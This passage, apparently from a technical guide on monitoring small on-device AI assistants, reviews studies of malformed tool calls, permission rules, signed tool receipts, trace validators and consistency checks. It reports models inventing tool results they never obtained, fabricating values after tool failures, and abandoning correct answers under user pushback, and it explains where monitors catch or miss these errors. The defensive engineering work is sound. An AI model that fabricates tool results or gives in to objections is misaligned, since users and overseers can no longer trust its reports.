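Comparing the call with the question would catch the error. If the technician typed "pump 3" and the call contains 2, ordinary code can detect the difference. Gurram suggests this kind of check and found that it separated corrupted calls from clean ones, but the test was partly circular because the corruption consisted of replacing values from the question. The check also fails if the technician writes "the one that's making the noise", because the question then has no pump number to compare.

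### Malformed calls from small models

Models usually write their calls in JSON, the format of the work order above, which gives each value a name. If the software can't read the JSON, it can't run the tool, which is safer than running the wrong call but leaves the task undone.

In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) gave 100 requests to five models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024. Each request named one of five mock tools and listed every value to pass to it, so the model only had to copy them into the right format. The best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced a correct call for 79% of the requests. Three older models never got above 7%.

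Even the 79% depended on a program that searched each reply for something resembling JSON and discarded the text around it. Each model answered every request twice, once with random sampling and once without, for a total of 1,000 replies. Only five were valid JSON as they stood. The program couldn't recover any JSON in 688 of the 732 failures, and only three failures were due to a wrong value. The requests made it unusually easy to get the values right because they dictated the arguments, which a real technician doesn't do.

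An average success rate can also hide a tool that never works. Without random sampling, Qwen2.5-1.5B handled every calculation, task and email request correctly but failed all 20 weather requests because of their formatting. Developers should therefore test each tool separately. Random sampling cut the success rate of the 0.5-billion-parameter model from 72% to 32% but made no clear difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

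These failures also occur in finished apps. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes five days in April spent building a small model into Palabrita, an Android word-guessing game. The game ran either Gemma 4 E2B or the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. At first, the model had to write a complete puzzle in JSON, with a word, a category, a difficulty rating and five hints.

| What went wrong | How often | What helped |
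|---|---|---|
| The model wrapped the JSON in formatting marks for program code | Most early replies, then 20–30% after the prompt forbade it | Removing the marks before reading the JSON |
| It translated the field names, for example writing "dicas" for "hints" | 15–20% of the replies from Qwen3 0.6B that the app managed to read | Identifying each field by its type of value |
| The text contained corrupted characters | Under 5% | Deleting them |
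| The word had the wrong number of letters | 30–50% early on, then 10–15% with stricter prompts | Taking words from a fixed list |
| The output became repetitive | After about three puzzles with Qwen3 0.6B and five to seven with Gemma 4 E2B | Starting a new session every five puzzles |

The frequencies are one developer's rough observations, but the fixes are instructive. When a reply failed a check, the app told the model exactly what was wrong, which worked better than repeating the original request. Asking for fewer fields also helped. Oliveira points out that if each field has an 85% chance of being right and errors are independent, all seven fields will be right 32% of the time (0.85⁷), but with only two fields, both will be right 72% of the time (0.85²). By the end of the project, the model wrote only three hints for a word that the app supplied, and the app had generic hints ready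 in case the model failed.

Some repairs that are harmless in a game would be dangerous in a maintenance assistant. The software can identify fields by their type when the puzzle has one word and one list of hints. But a work order might contain two numbers, the pump and the priority, and software that guessed which was which could turn a priority-2 order for pump 3 into a priority-3 order for pump 2. The software can safely remove formatting marks, but it should reject a call with unrecognized field names and ask the model to try again. The trace should contain both the original text and the repaired call, so that a reviewer can tell which was wrong.

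Another option is constrained decoding, where the software lets the model choose only tokens that keep the output valid. Oliveira recommends that developers of on-device software build it in. It would prevent most formatting errors, but the model could still write a correctly formatted order for pump 2.

### Training a very small model to use a phone

Training on a device's own tools can make even tiny models useful. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) worked with FunctionGemma, a Google model with 270 million parameters. They generated about 9,500 example conversations covering 15 phone functions, such as sending a text message or changing the screen brightness. They trained one version on 90% of these examples and another on a mix of their examples and Google's, which cover seven other kinds of task.

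| Version of the model | Requests handled exactly right: the 15 new functions | Requests handled exactly right: Google's seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.3% | 58.8% |
| Google's version, trained on its own seven tasks | 17.2% | 90.3% |
| Trained on the new functions | 76.5% | 60.2% |
| Trained on both | 76.5% | 82.3% |

Google's specialized version did worse than the original model on the new functions, presumably because it had learned to choose from its seven familiar tasks. A developer who trains a model on the sensor tool should therefore check that it can still create work orders.

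The version trained only on the new functions chose the right function for all 965 test requests. All of its errors were in the arguments, and most were omissions of an optional setting. When Rezagholizadeh and Samiee let the phone fill in two such settings with default values, the score rose from 76.5% to 100%. The second score is generous because the scoring as described would count an omission as correct even if the default wasn't what the user wanted. One of the two settings, for example, determines whether the phone dials a number immediately or only opens the dial pad.

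The test requests came from the same generator as the training data, so real users would probably get worse results. The accuracy figures are also for the unquantized model, while the demonstration app used a quantized one. The model takes up only 286 MB, but in informal trials on a Pixel 8 Pro, a request took about 13 seconds from start to finish, so a user might turn on the flashlight faster by hand.

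### Permission rules outside the model

A developer can write in the prompt that only supervisors may create emergency orders, but the model may not follow this rule. Software between the model and the tools can enforce it whatever the model writes.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) proposes a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the maintenance assistant asks to create a work order, a rule could check whether the pump in the call differs from the pump in the question and, if so, ask the technician to confirm. The software can also stop the run, carry out a fixed action instead, or ask the model to reconsider. It checks the rule after the model has written the call but before the tool runs, so it can prevent an action rather than just report it.

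Checking a condition took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents' tasks took about 10 to 25 seconds. Rules like these should therefore add little delay even on a slow device, unless they have to wait for a person or another model reply.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on three kinds of agent:

- A programming agent received requests for 25 kinds of risky code. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that it tried to run. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the intended fault. On inspection, 58 of the flagged programs turned out to be harmless.
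- A household robot agent had carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. With the rules, it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%.
- A self-driving system obeyed the traffic rules in every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously broken them or become stuck.

The researchers wrote the rules for the first two agents from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, and adopted the third agent's rules from earlier work on the same scenarios. The results therefore show that rules can block hazards somebody has already described, but provide little evidence about whether they can block new ones.

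A language model can draft the rules, but someone has to review them. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, wrote rules that stopped 87% of the risky programs in a test on unseen examples and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Its rules missed sensitive files that weren't in its examples. To stop the robot from pouring water on a laptop, it banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. A similar rule for the tablet might block correct work orders along with wrong ones.

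### Comparing the report with what the tools returned

Permission rules apply to the tool call. To check what the assistant says afterwards, the software needs a record of what the tool returned. If the assistant reports 86 °C, the software can look for that reading in the sensor's logged output, much as a grounding check looks for support in retrieved passages.

For an action, the software can also read the result back from the system the tool changed. If the assistant reports a new work order, the software looks it up in the order system and checks that the pump, task and priority match the report. While the tablet is offline, the order will be in the local queue, so the assistant should say that it is waiting to be sent. Checking the queue before each new order also prevents duplicates when the model fails to stop.

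When a tool fails, the model may make up a plausible value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests this across 16 subject areas and eight types of failure. The agent has to call a tool, gets nothing usable back and has no other way to find the value. The strongest influence on the model's honesty was whether the tool signalled that it had failed. If the sensor on pump 3 loses power, its tool should presumably return an explicit error, since an empty reply or a zero leaves the model to guess. The paper also examined nine agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do after a failure. A prompt written for tool failures reduced dishonest answers by a factor of about ten and produced a flag that a monitor can read.

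*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the software that runs a model's tools issue a receipt for each call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few important facts, such as a name or a price. The software signs it with a secret key, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened.

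The model's prompt includes the tool's output and the receipt's number, but not the key. After its answer, the model lists each claim with the receipt that supports it and states whether the claim is a direct result or an inference. The software then looks up the receipts and checks the claims against their counts and facts. It can make some of these checks without the list, for example when the answer gives five results and the receipt records three.

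Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a deliberately inserted error.

| Inserted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
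| A source that the model never opened | 78.4% |

The checks took about 12 milliseconds per answer and raised false alarms on 4% of the error-free scenarios. If 20 of 1,000 answers contained errors, at these rates the monitor would catch about 18 of them and raise about 39 false alarms. Real errors may be subtler than inserted ones, though. Open-weight models supplied the list of claims only about 85% of the time, and the software treated any answer without the list as unsupported.

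A valid receipt shows that the software made a call and what the call returned, but not that the call was the right one or that the result was accurate. Order 4417 and a reading from a faulty sensor would both have valid receipts.

On a single tablet, a log that the model can't edit would reveal most of the same errors. Signatures become useful when someone might alter the log, or when the tablet passes it to another system at the depot. The signing key must then be stored where the model's tools can't reach it, which matters most for an assistant with access to a PC's files. The developer should also sign the whole receipt. In Basu's published format, the signature covers the hashes but not the number of results or the extracted facts, which are the parts the software compares with the answer.

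### Scoring the trace instead of the answer

Researchers have usually graded tool-using models by their final answers. Gurram measured how much this matters by rescoring 33,583 traces from 13 models using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shop tools. The study first appeared in April 2026, and a later version replaced its main measurements. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Four have open weights and 3 to 14 billion parameters, but only their final answers survive, so they are missing from the strictest comparisons.

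Most of the simulated tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so software can work out what a correct run should contain. Gurram's validator, which uses no language model, applies four tests:

- Tools: the model made every call that the question required, in the right order where order matters.
- Parameters: the arguments that the software actually executed match the question.
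- State: the run made the changes that the user asked for and no others. This test applies only to tasks that change something.
- Answer: the required values are present, and every value comes from a correct tool result, from the question, or from a simple calculation such as an average.

A run counts as correct only if it passes all the tests that apply. An assistant asked about another pump would fail if it read pump 2's sensor, even if it reported that temperature accurately, because the validator accepts only values from the right pump.

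Gurram compared these scores with those of a simple text heuristic, which passes an answer if it contains the opening of a reference text or one of that text's first few longer words. But the reference texts in this benchmark describe the task instead of giving the answer. For a question about the weather in Mumbai, the reference might be "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an answer with an invented temperature would pass if it mentioned the city.

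The heuristic gave 306 traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, a score of 63.4%, while the validator gave the same traces 5.6%. The model had executed no tool in 94% of the traces. The two methods' rankings of seven models were almost unrelated.

Three people also labelled 100 traces, using the same descriptive references. They agreed closely with one another but differed from the validator on 18 of the 85 traces it could score. A comparison with the correct tool results supported the validator in 16 of those cases and the people in none. In eight of the 18, the model had described a plausible result without running any tool, which is evidently hard to notice for people who see only a fluent answer.

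The validator has weaknesses too. Gurram developed its rules while looking at some of the same data, and a single person settled the 18 disagreements. But changing any one of 20 scoring choices moved average accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, far less than the gap between 63.4% and 5.6%.

### The effect of one wrong argument

To measure the damage from a call like the one for pump 2, Gurram ran tasks twice with the same model. In one run, the software replaced one argument of the first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London or a date 180 days off. The model then received the result for the wrong value and could notice the mistake and repeat the call.

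Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed validation, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The models rarely recovered. In 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the model never made the call with the correct argument.

Part of this rise follows from the scoring, because a run with an uncorrected argument fails the parameter test regardless of the answer. But in 135 of those 157 cases, the answer also contained values that the correct result didn't support. The experiment doesn't show how often models choose wrong arguments by themselves.

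Graders that compared only the final answer with the reference detected little of the damage. A panel of three language models measured a rise of 2.5 percentage points instead of 22, and the text heuristic showed a small improvement. An answer about the wrong city can be as fluent and detailed as one about the right city.

Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed almost unaffected, with error rates of 94.9% and 95.4%, because it executed so few calls that the software rarely had an argument to change. A developer who tests robustness this way should therefore first check that the model uses its tools.

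### Results without a call

The 13 models differed greatly in how often they reported a tool result they had not obtained. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B never did so, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did in 38.5% of its traces and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, in 42.5%. These rates are probably underestimates, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model identified.

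The test harness, the software that ran the models and their tools, was partly responsible. It let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same reply. If a reply contained both, the harness ended the run without executing the call, so the user saw the result the model had expected. This happened in 462 of the 469 commercial-model traces with no executed tool call.

A technician would still have received an invented temperature, but changing the software can prevent many of these errors. The harness could stop the model as soon as it finishes writing a call, or reject a final answer that follows a call that was never executed. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of traces with this harness and in 93.5% with its native tool-call format.

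The harness caused another problem by giving the models the tools' names and descriptions but not the names of their parameters, so the models guessed, writing "duration" where the tool expected "duration_minutes". When Gurram added the missing information in a new run, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Before replacing a model that makes many malformed calls, a developer should check how the prompt describes the tools.

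The simulated tools don't seem to be the cause. In a separate pilot, four OpenAI models invented results in 13.8% of tasks with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

### A fast monitor compared with chance

Gurram also tested a monitor that seems ideal for a small device because it uses no language model and takes about 7 microseconds per trace. It withholds the answer after a second failed tool call, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. It also records expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning but doesn't act on them.

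On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks where users saw a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%, according to the text heuristic. Withholding the same number at random would have lowered the share to 37.1%, because users would have seen fewer answers. So only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing the right answers to withhold.

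Random abstention is the right comparison because it withholds the same number of answers as the monitor and requires no skill. On average it leaves the risk unchanged, since it removes right and wrong answers in proportion. The monitor in the earlier example withheld 25 of 100 answers and caught 15 of the 20 wrong ones. It was clearly useful, because withholding 25 answers at random would have caught only five wrong ones on average.

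The monitor did worse when scored with the validator. On the 475 tasks that the validator could score, GPT-4o-mini without the monitor was wrong 331 times, or 70% of the time. The monitor withheld answers to 186 tasks. Choosing 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 errors (186 × 0.70), but the monitor caught 100, and the model had answered the other 86 tasks correctly without it. The comparison is noisy, because it uses separate runs and two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of labels. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the monitor can recognize wrong answers. Gurram has withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of the study, that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools.

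The rule that counted failed calls worked only while the harness was causing them, and once the prompt included the parameter names, it applied to just 2.7% of traces. The number rule often withheld good answers, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. For the maintenance assistant, a similar rule should check only numbers with units, such as temperatures and torques.

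Neither rule detects a valid call with a wrong argument. The call for pump 2, for example, runs without an error, and every number in the answer comes from a tool. The monitor as built also missed results reported without any call, because its number rule had no tool output to compare them with. A developer could fix this by withholding any answer that claims a reading or a new work order when the log contains no matching call.

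The validator would catch all of these errors, but it can't run on the tablet at the pump because it needs the correct calls and results in advance. Gurram could derive them because the questions followed 38 known templates and the simulated tools could repeat any result. A technician's question follows no template, and a real sensor may give a different reading a minute later. Software that could work out the right calls for every question would also remove the need for the model to choose them.

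The developer can use a validator at the depot, with simulated pumps with known temperatures and a copy of the order system. The developer should also check the stored solutions for those tests. In Gurram's benchmark, the expected sequence of calls contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks, often because the program that generated the tasks put one product or date in the question and another in the solution.

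## Consistency across rewordings and turns

A consistency check compares the model's answers with one another, so unlike the validator at the depot, it doesn't need a reference answer. If two technicians ask for the temperature limit of the same bearing in different words, and the maintenance assistant tells one 80 °C and the other 90 °C, the monitor can detect without the manual that at least one answer is wrong.

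A model is consistent if it gives the same substantive answer whenever nothing relevant to the question has changed. The wording may differ, so "80 °C", "eighty degrees" and "176 °F" count as the same answer. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (Lee and Park, 2026) also separates consistency from correctness, noting that a model can be consistently wrong. A consistent model should still change its answer when the facts change.

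Suppose, as before, that the manual allows 80 °C in normal running and 90 °C for the first hour after a cold start.

| What the assistant does | Consistent? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the normal limit as 85 °C in every wording. | Yes | No |
| It says 80 °C, learns that the pump started from cold twenty minutes ago, and changes to 90 °C. | Yes, because a relevant fact has changed | Yes |
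| It says 80 °C, the technician replies "I don't think that's right", and it changes to 90 °C. | No | Only at first |
| It says 80 °C when asked for the normal limit and 90 °C when asked for the highest temperature the manual ever allows. | Yes, because the questions differ | Yes |

No consistency check can catch the first error. The last row is a problem for anyone building such a check, because a careless rewording makes a good model look unstable.

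### Measuring consistency across rewordings

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures of consistency. To see how they differ, suppose a developer asks the assistant four questions, each in its original wording and four rewordings.

| Question | Correct answers out of five | Original wording | Majority of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing limit | 5 | Right | Right |
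| Bolt torque | 4 | Wrong | Right |
| Oil grade | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| Seal part number | 0 | Wrong | Wrong |

- Average accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct: 10 of 20, or 50%.
- Strict accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording: one of four, or 25%.
- Best-case accuracy is the share that it gets right in at least one wording: three of four, or 75%.
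- The conflict rate is the share of questions whose wordings produce different results. Torque and oil grade do, so it is 50%.
- The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the original wording and the majority disagree, which is also 50% here.
- The flip rate covers only questions that the model got right in the original wording. The majority is wrong on one of those two, so the rate is 50%.

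An ordinary test would use only the original wordings and report 50% accuracy. The majority answers also score 50%, so accuracy looks stable even though the result changed for half the questions, with one going from right to wrong and another from wrong to right.

These measures compare only the grades, so if the assistant gave five different wrong part numbers for the seal, the question would still count as free of conflict. Strict and best-case accuracy also depend on the number of wordings. A model that gets each wording right 90% of the time, independently, has a strict accuracy of 59% with five wordings (0.9⁵) and 39% with nine. Best-case accuracy is close to meaningless for yes-or-no questions, since random guessing would get at least one of five wordings right 97% of the time.

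### How the researchers made the rewordings

Faghih and colleagues used two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question, sometimes in a particular tone, such as formal or casual. The researchers discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two versions asked for the same thing, and an entailment classifier checked that each implied the other. The researchers turned off random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the wording.

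People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with this procedure 92–98% of the time. That may be too low for strict accuracy, because a single altered problem can create a conflict and spoil a strict score. Agreement was lowest for school mathematics, at 92.4%, and each of those problems had about 8.4 rewordings. If the rewordings in the other 7.6% of pairs really did change the problem and were spread evenly, about half of the sets would contain at least one altered problem (1 − 0.924^8.4).

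The mismatch rate is less sensitive to bad rewordings because a single one rarely changes the majority. When the researchers also required GPT-5 to approve every rewording of the school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, but that of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell only from 11.4% to 10.8%. The small model therefore seems to be unstable even when the rewordings are sound.

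### What changes with model size

The study covered 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording and never more than 7.3 points away. But mismatch rates reached 23%.

Qwen3-1.7B's overall accuracy can stay the same even when many of its individual answers change. On 385 questions about common misconceptions, it scored 16.9% with the original wording and 16.9% when its majority answer across rewordings was used. The published rates imply that switching to the majority answer made about 22 correct answers incorrect and gave correct answers to about 22 other questions. In another 45 or so cases, the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

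Six of the models belong to the Qwen3 family, which makes it possible to compare sizes. The table gives results without long reasoning.

| Parameters | School mathematics: original wording right | School mathematics: every wording right | School mathematics: mismatch | Factual questions: original wording right | Factual questions: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7% | 22.2% | 17.7% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
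| 1.7 billion | 83.1% | 47.1% | 11.4% | 1.1% | 21.8% |
| 4 billion | 90.8% | 59.6% | 5.7% | 1.7% | 20.3% |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 62.3% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 16.3% |
| 14 billion | 94.6% | 68.1% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| 32 billion | 94.2% | 67.9% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 15.0% |

Larger models answered mathematics questions much more consistently, though most of the improvement came by 4 billion parameters, a size that fits on a tablet. Size made far less difference to consistency on obscure facts, which none of these models knew. The smallest model had the lowest mismatch rate on those facts because it declined to answer 90% of the questions.

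Long reasoning had similarly mixed effects. It lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter model's mismatch rate from 17.7% to 12.5% on school mathematics but raised it from 9.1% to 28.4% on the factual questions. With reasoning on, the model attempted many more of the factual questions and was nearly always wrong.

These models answered from memory. The maintenance assistant can draw on the manual, which may make its answers more consistent, but rewording a question can change which passages the search software retrieves. The trace should therefore include the passages retrieved for each wording. If the passages differ, the developer should check the search before attributing inconsistent answers to the model.

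Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested two 7-billion-parameter models quantized to 4 bits, a form closer to what a device runs. Their accuracy on about 600 multiple-choice science questions fell by 6 to 10 percentage points when the questions were reworded. Each model answered rewordings written by the other, and the automatic checks covered only length and whether the text had changed, not meaning. Manual inspection found that some rewordings added or left out information. A tablet whose own model writes the rewordings would have the same problem, so a developer would do better to prepare and review fixed wordings for common questions.

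### Using disagreement to improve or withhold answers

Faghih and colleagues also tried to make use of the instability. They asked each model to write several rewordings of a question and then give one answer with all of them in context. The share of correct answers to factual questions rose for six of the seven models, but by only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. The share of wrong answers often rose much more. Qwen3-8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% and its wrong answers from 48.3% to 76.3%, because it declined far fewer questions. For a maintenance assistant, the harm from the extra wrong answers would outweigh the small gain in correct ones.

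Comparing the answers and withholding the doubtful ones seems more promising. At the rates the study reports for Qwen3-4B in school mathematics, 92 of 1,000 answers would be wrong.

| Rule | Answers withheld | Risk of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 9.2% |
| Withhold if any wording gives a different result | 365 | 6.7% |
| Withhold if the answer differs from the majority | 57 | 6.8% |

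The majority rule achieves almost the same risk while withholding far fewer answers. These figures depend on grading each answer as right or wrong, which a monitor in the field can't do. It would instead compare the numbers in the answers, and could also catch some cases where the wordings produce different wrong numbers. It would still miss most errors, because a model that answers one wording incorrectly usually answers the others incorrectly too.

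### Stable because it ignores the evidence

The assistant that lost access to its manual in the earlier example would score very well on a consistency test, because it gives 80 °C from memory however the technician words the question. The retrieved passages don't change its answer either.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, tested whether models that answer questions about chest X-rays change their answers when a question is reworded. They collected 26,850 questions and 92,856 rewordings. A language model kept a rewording only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original question for every possible X-ray. This filter rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation, such as changing "Is there a fracture?" to "Is a fracture absent?" The chest X-ray models changed their answers in 3% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and the hospital data.

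For three models, the researchers also replaced the X-ray with a blank image or another patient's X-ray. A model that relies on the image should often change its answer.

| Model | Changed its answer after rewording | Changed its answer with a blank image | Changed its answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 33.6% | 30.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 15.0% | 19.6% |
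| CheXagent | 28.1% | 28.8% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B was the steadiest of the three and apparently made the least use of the image. But the figures in the last two columns are hard to interpret alone. If only one patient in ten had the condition, a perfect model that answered "no" to blank images would change only 10% of its answers when the X-rays were replaced with blanks, and only 18% when they were randomly swapped.

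Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest a trade-off between stability and use of the image. Three models are too few to establish one, and CheXagent doesn't fit, since it was less stable than MedGemma-4B and also seemed to use the image less. In a broader test on images from the same hospital, which counted each rewording separately, MedGemma-27B was less stable than MedGemma-4B (10.6% against 6.7%). The results do support the narrower claim that a low flip rate doesn't prove that a model uses its evidence. A version of MedGemma-4B that the researchers had retrained throughout had the lowest flip rate on the American images, 3.3%, but answered only 40% of the questions correctly on Spanish images.

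A developer should pair every rewording test with the earlier test that changes the limit in a copy of the manual, because the assistant without its manual passes the rewording test but fails the other one.

### Tracking claims and commitments through a conversation

Within a conversation, a monitor can look for contradictions by keeping a list of what the assistant has claimed and promised. Each entry needs a subject, a value, the conditions under which it holds, a time and a source. For the technician's questions about pump 3, the list might look like this:

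| Time | Claim or commitment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Bearing limit in normal running: 80 °C | Manual |
| 10:02 | Bearing temperature: 86 °C | Sensor |
| 10:03 | The pump has been running since yesterday | Technician |
| 10:04 | No work order before the supervisor approves it | The assistant's promise |
| 10:09 | Bearing limit in normal running: 90 °C | None |

Ordinary code can compare the entries. The two limits have the same subject and conditions but different values, and no new source arrived between them, so the monitor flags a contradiction. A sensor reading of 78 °C at 10:20 wouldn't contradict the earlier 86 °C, because temperatures change. A work order at 10:11 would break the assistant's promise unless the list also contained the supervisor's approval.

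The hard part is extracting the entries from free text. Simple rules can find numbers with units but may fail to identify which pump "it" refers to. The developer could have the model fill in the fields, although very small models often produce malformed records. Using a small entailment classifier to compare two sentences is also risky, since the one Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried tended to accept near-copies in which a single fact had changed.

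Lee and Park tested a related record, kept by the model itself. Before each decision, the model sorts its information into facts, assumptions and signals about what matters, and carries this record into later turns. In a group of newer models, the rate at which they reversed a decision after seeing their own earlier answer fell from 38.5% to 6.9%. The tests used Korean-language scenarios about students' decisions and models from four large AI companies, so the effect on a small local model is uncertain. Lee and Park measured only consistency. If the model records a wrong limit as a fact, the record could make the error last longer.

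### When the user gives the facts one at a time

A technician rarely types a complete request in one message. They might ask for a work order, then mention the pump, then add that the job can wait until Friday. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affected 15 models from 2024 and 2025. They split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

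Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The drop was large for tool calls, the task closest to creating a work order. The table gives the share of correct calls for three fairly small open models.

| Model | Complete instruction | All the pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 83.0% | 45.5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 56.1% | 49.8% | 13.8% |
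| Phi-4 | 82.7% | 76.0% | 34.1% |

The middle column shows that rewording accounts for little of the loss. The models had the same information in the last two columns, and in the conversation they could even try several times, because it continued until an answer was right or the pieces ran out.

The models' reliability fell more than their ability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Good runs scored only 16% lower than with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers. Long reasoning didn't help, and turning off random sampling helped little.

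Repeating the user's facts helped. GPT-4o-mini averaged 86.8% on four tasks with complete instructions and 50.4% with one piece per turn. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised the 50.4% average to 61.8%. Listing them all once at the end raised it to 66.5%, but the model's earlier mistakes were still in the conversation. When the model received the same list in a new conversation, it scored 84.4%. Before the maintenance assistant creates a work order, the software could therefore collect the facts from its list of claims and give them to the model in a new session.

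*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes most of the failures behind the drop to models misreading what the user meant, not to a lack of ability. It reports that performance recovered substantially after software rewrote the user's input. It also notes that the simulated users never corrected the model's wrong assumptions. A real technician might correct them, so the losses in the field could be smaller.

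### Answers abandoned under pushback

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, measured how often very small models give up a correct answer when a user objects. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, both from 2024, trivia questions, then replied with one of four scripted objections. The table gives the share of correct answers that the model replaced with a wrong one.

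| Objection | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple doubt, ending in "Are you sure?" | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Everyone else says the answer is wrong | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| The user claims to be an expert | 37.7% | 37.2% |
| The answer upsets the user | 37.7% | 52.4% |
| All objections | 41.8% | 43.1% |

In another 1.4% and 8.2% of cases, respectively, the model withdrew its correct answer without giving a new one. The most effective objection for one model was among the least effective for the other, so a developer has to test the model that will run on the device.

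The models rarely corrected wrong answers after an objection. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so in 12.5% of cases and Llama-3.2-1B in 14.0%, though these rates come from only 34 questions per model. Qwen had answered 46.6% of the questions correctly in the first screening, and objecting to every answer would lower its accuracy to about 33%. At these rates, routinely asking "Are you sure?" would help only a model that was right less than about 22% of the time.

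A monitor that looks for these reversals can't just search for the correct value. The reply "You're right, it's not 80 °C, it's 90 °C" still contains the correct value, so a search for "80 °C" would find no change. Compared with a language model that judged the final answer, this kind of search underestimated the reversal rate by 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

Aamir and Bin Adil tried to predict a reversal just before the second reply by training a probe to find a simple pattern in the models' activations. In an early trial, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on its training examples. On new questions, the best results were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, close to guessing. More complex probes might do better, but developers should distrust any probe that hasn't been tested on new questions.

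The study didn't test what happens when the user asks again without objecting, so it's unclear how many answers would have changed anyway. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) made this comparison by replaying conversations with eleven large hosted models, with and without the objection, and counting only the difference. On moral questions, the effect of a mild opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger when the model was already unsure, as measured by whether its answers varied across 21 runs. A monitor could therefore treat inconsistent answers to rewordings of a question as a sign that an answer may change if the user objects.

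Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could distinguish correcting an error from giving in to the user, which a single flip rate would count as the same thing. In response to most of the polite objections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid the calculation in 70–91% of its replies, up from 15% without an objection, and usually arrived at the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its position without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one.

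For the maintenance assistant, the monitor should check what happened between the two answers. A new passage, a new sensor reading, a relevant fact from the technician or a corrected calculation can justify a change. If the trace contains only an objection, the software could show both answers with the manual passage and let the technician decide. It isn't always clear whether a change is justified, because an objection can include a plausible but false argument. *Who Flips?* (2026) isolates that case by giving models a coherent argument for a wrong option without any social pressure.

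### When a device could run these checks

Reading the list of claims takes little computation, so the tablet can check every conversation for contradictions. Rewording tests require the model to answer again, which uses time and battery power, so the developer has to choose when to run them.

Immediate checks are best suited to high-stakes requests. For example, before creating a work order, the assistant could rerun the bearing-limit question in two more prepared wordings, each in a fresh session so that the earlier answer can't influence the new one. If the three numbers differ, the software shows them to the technician and doesn't send the order.

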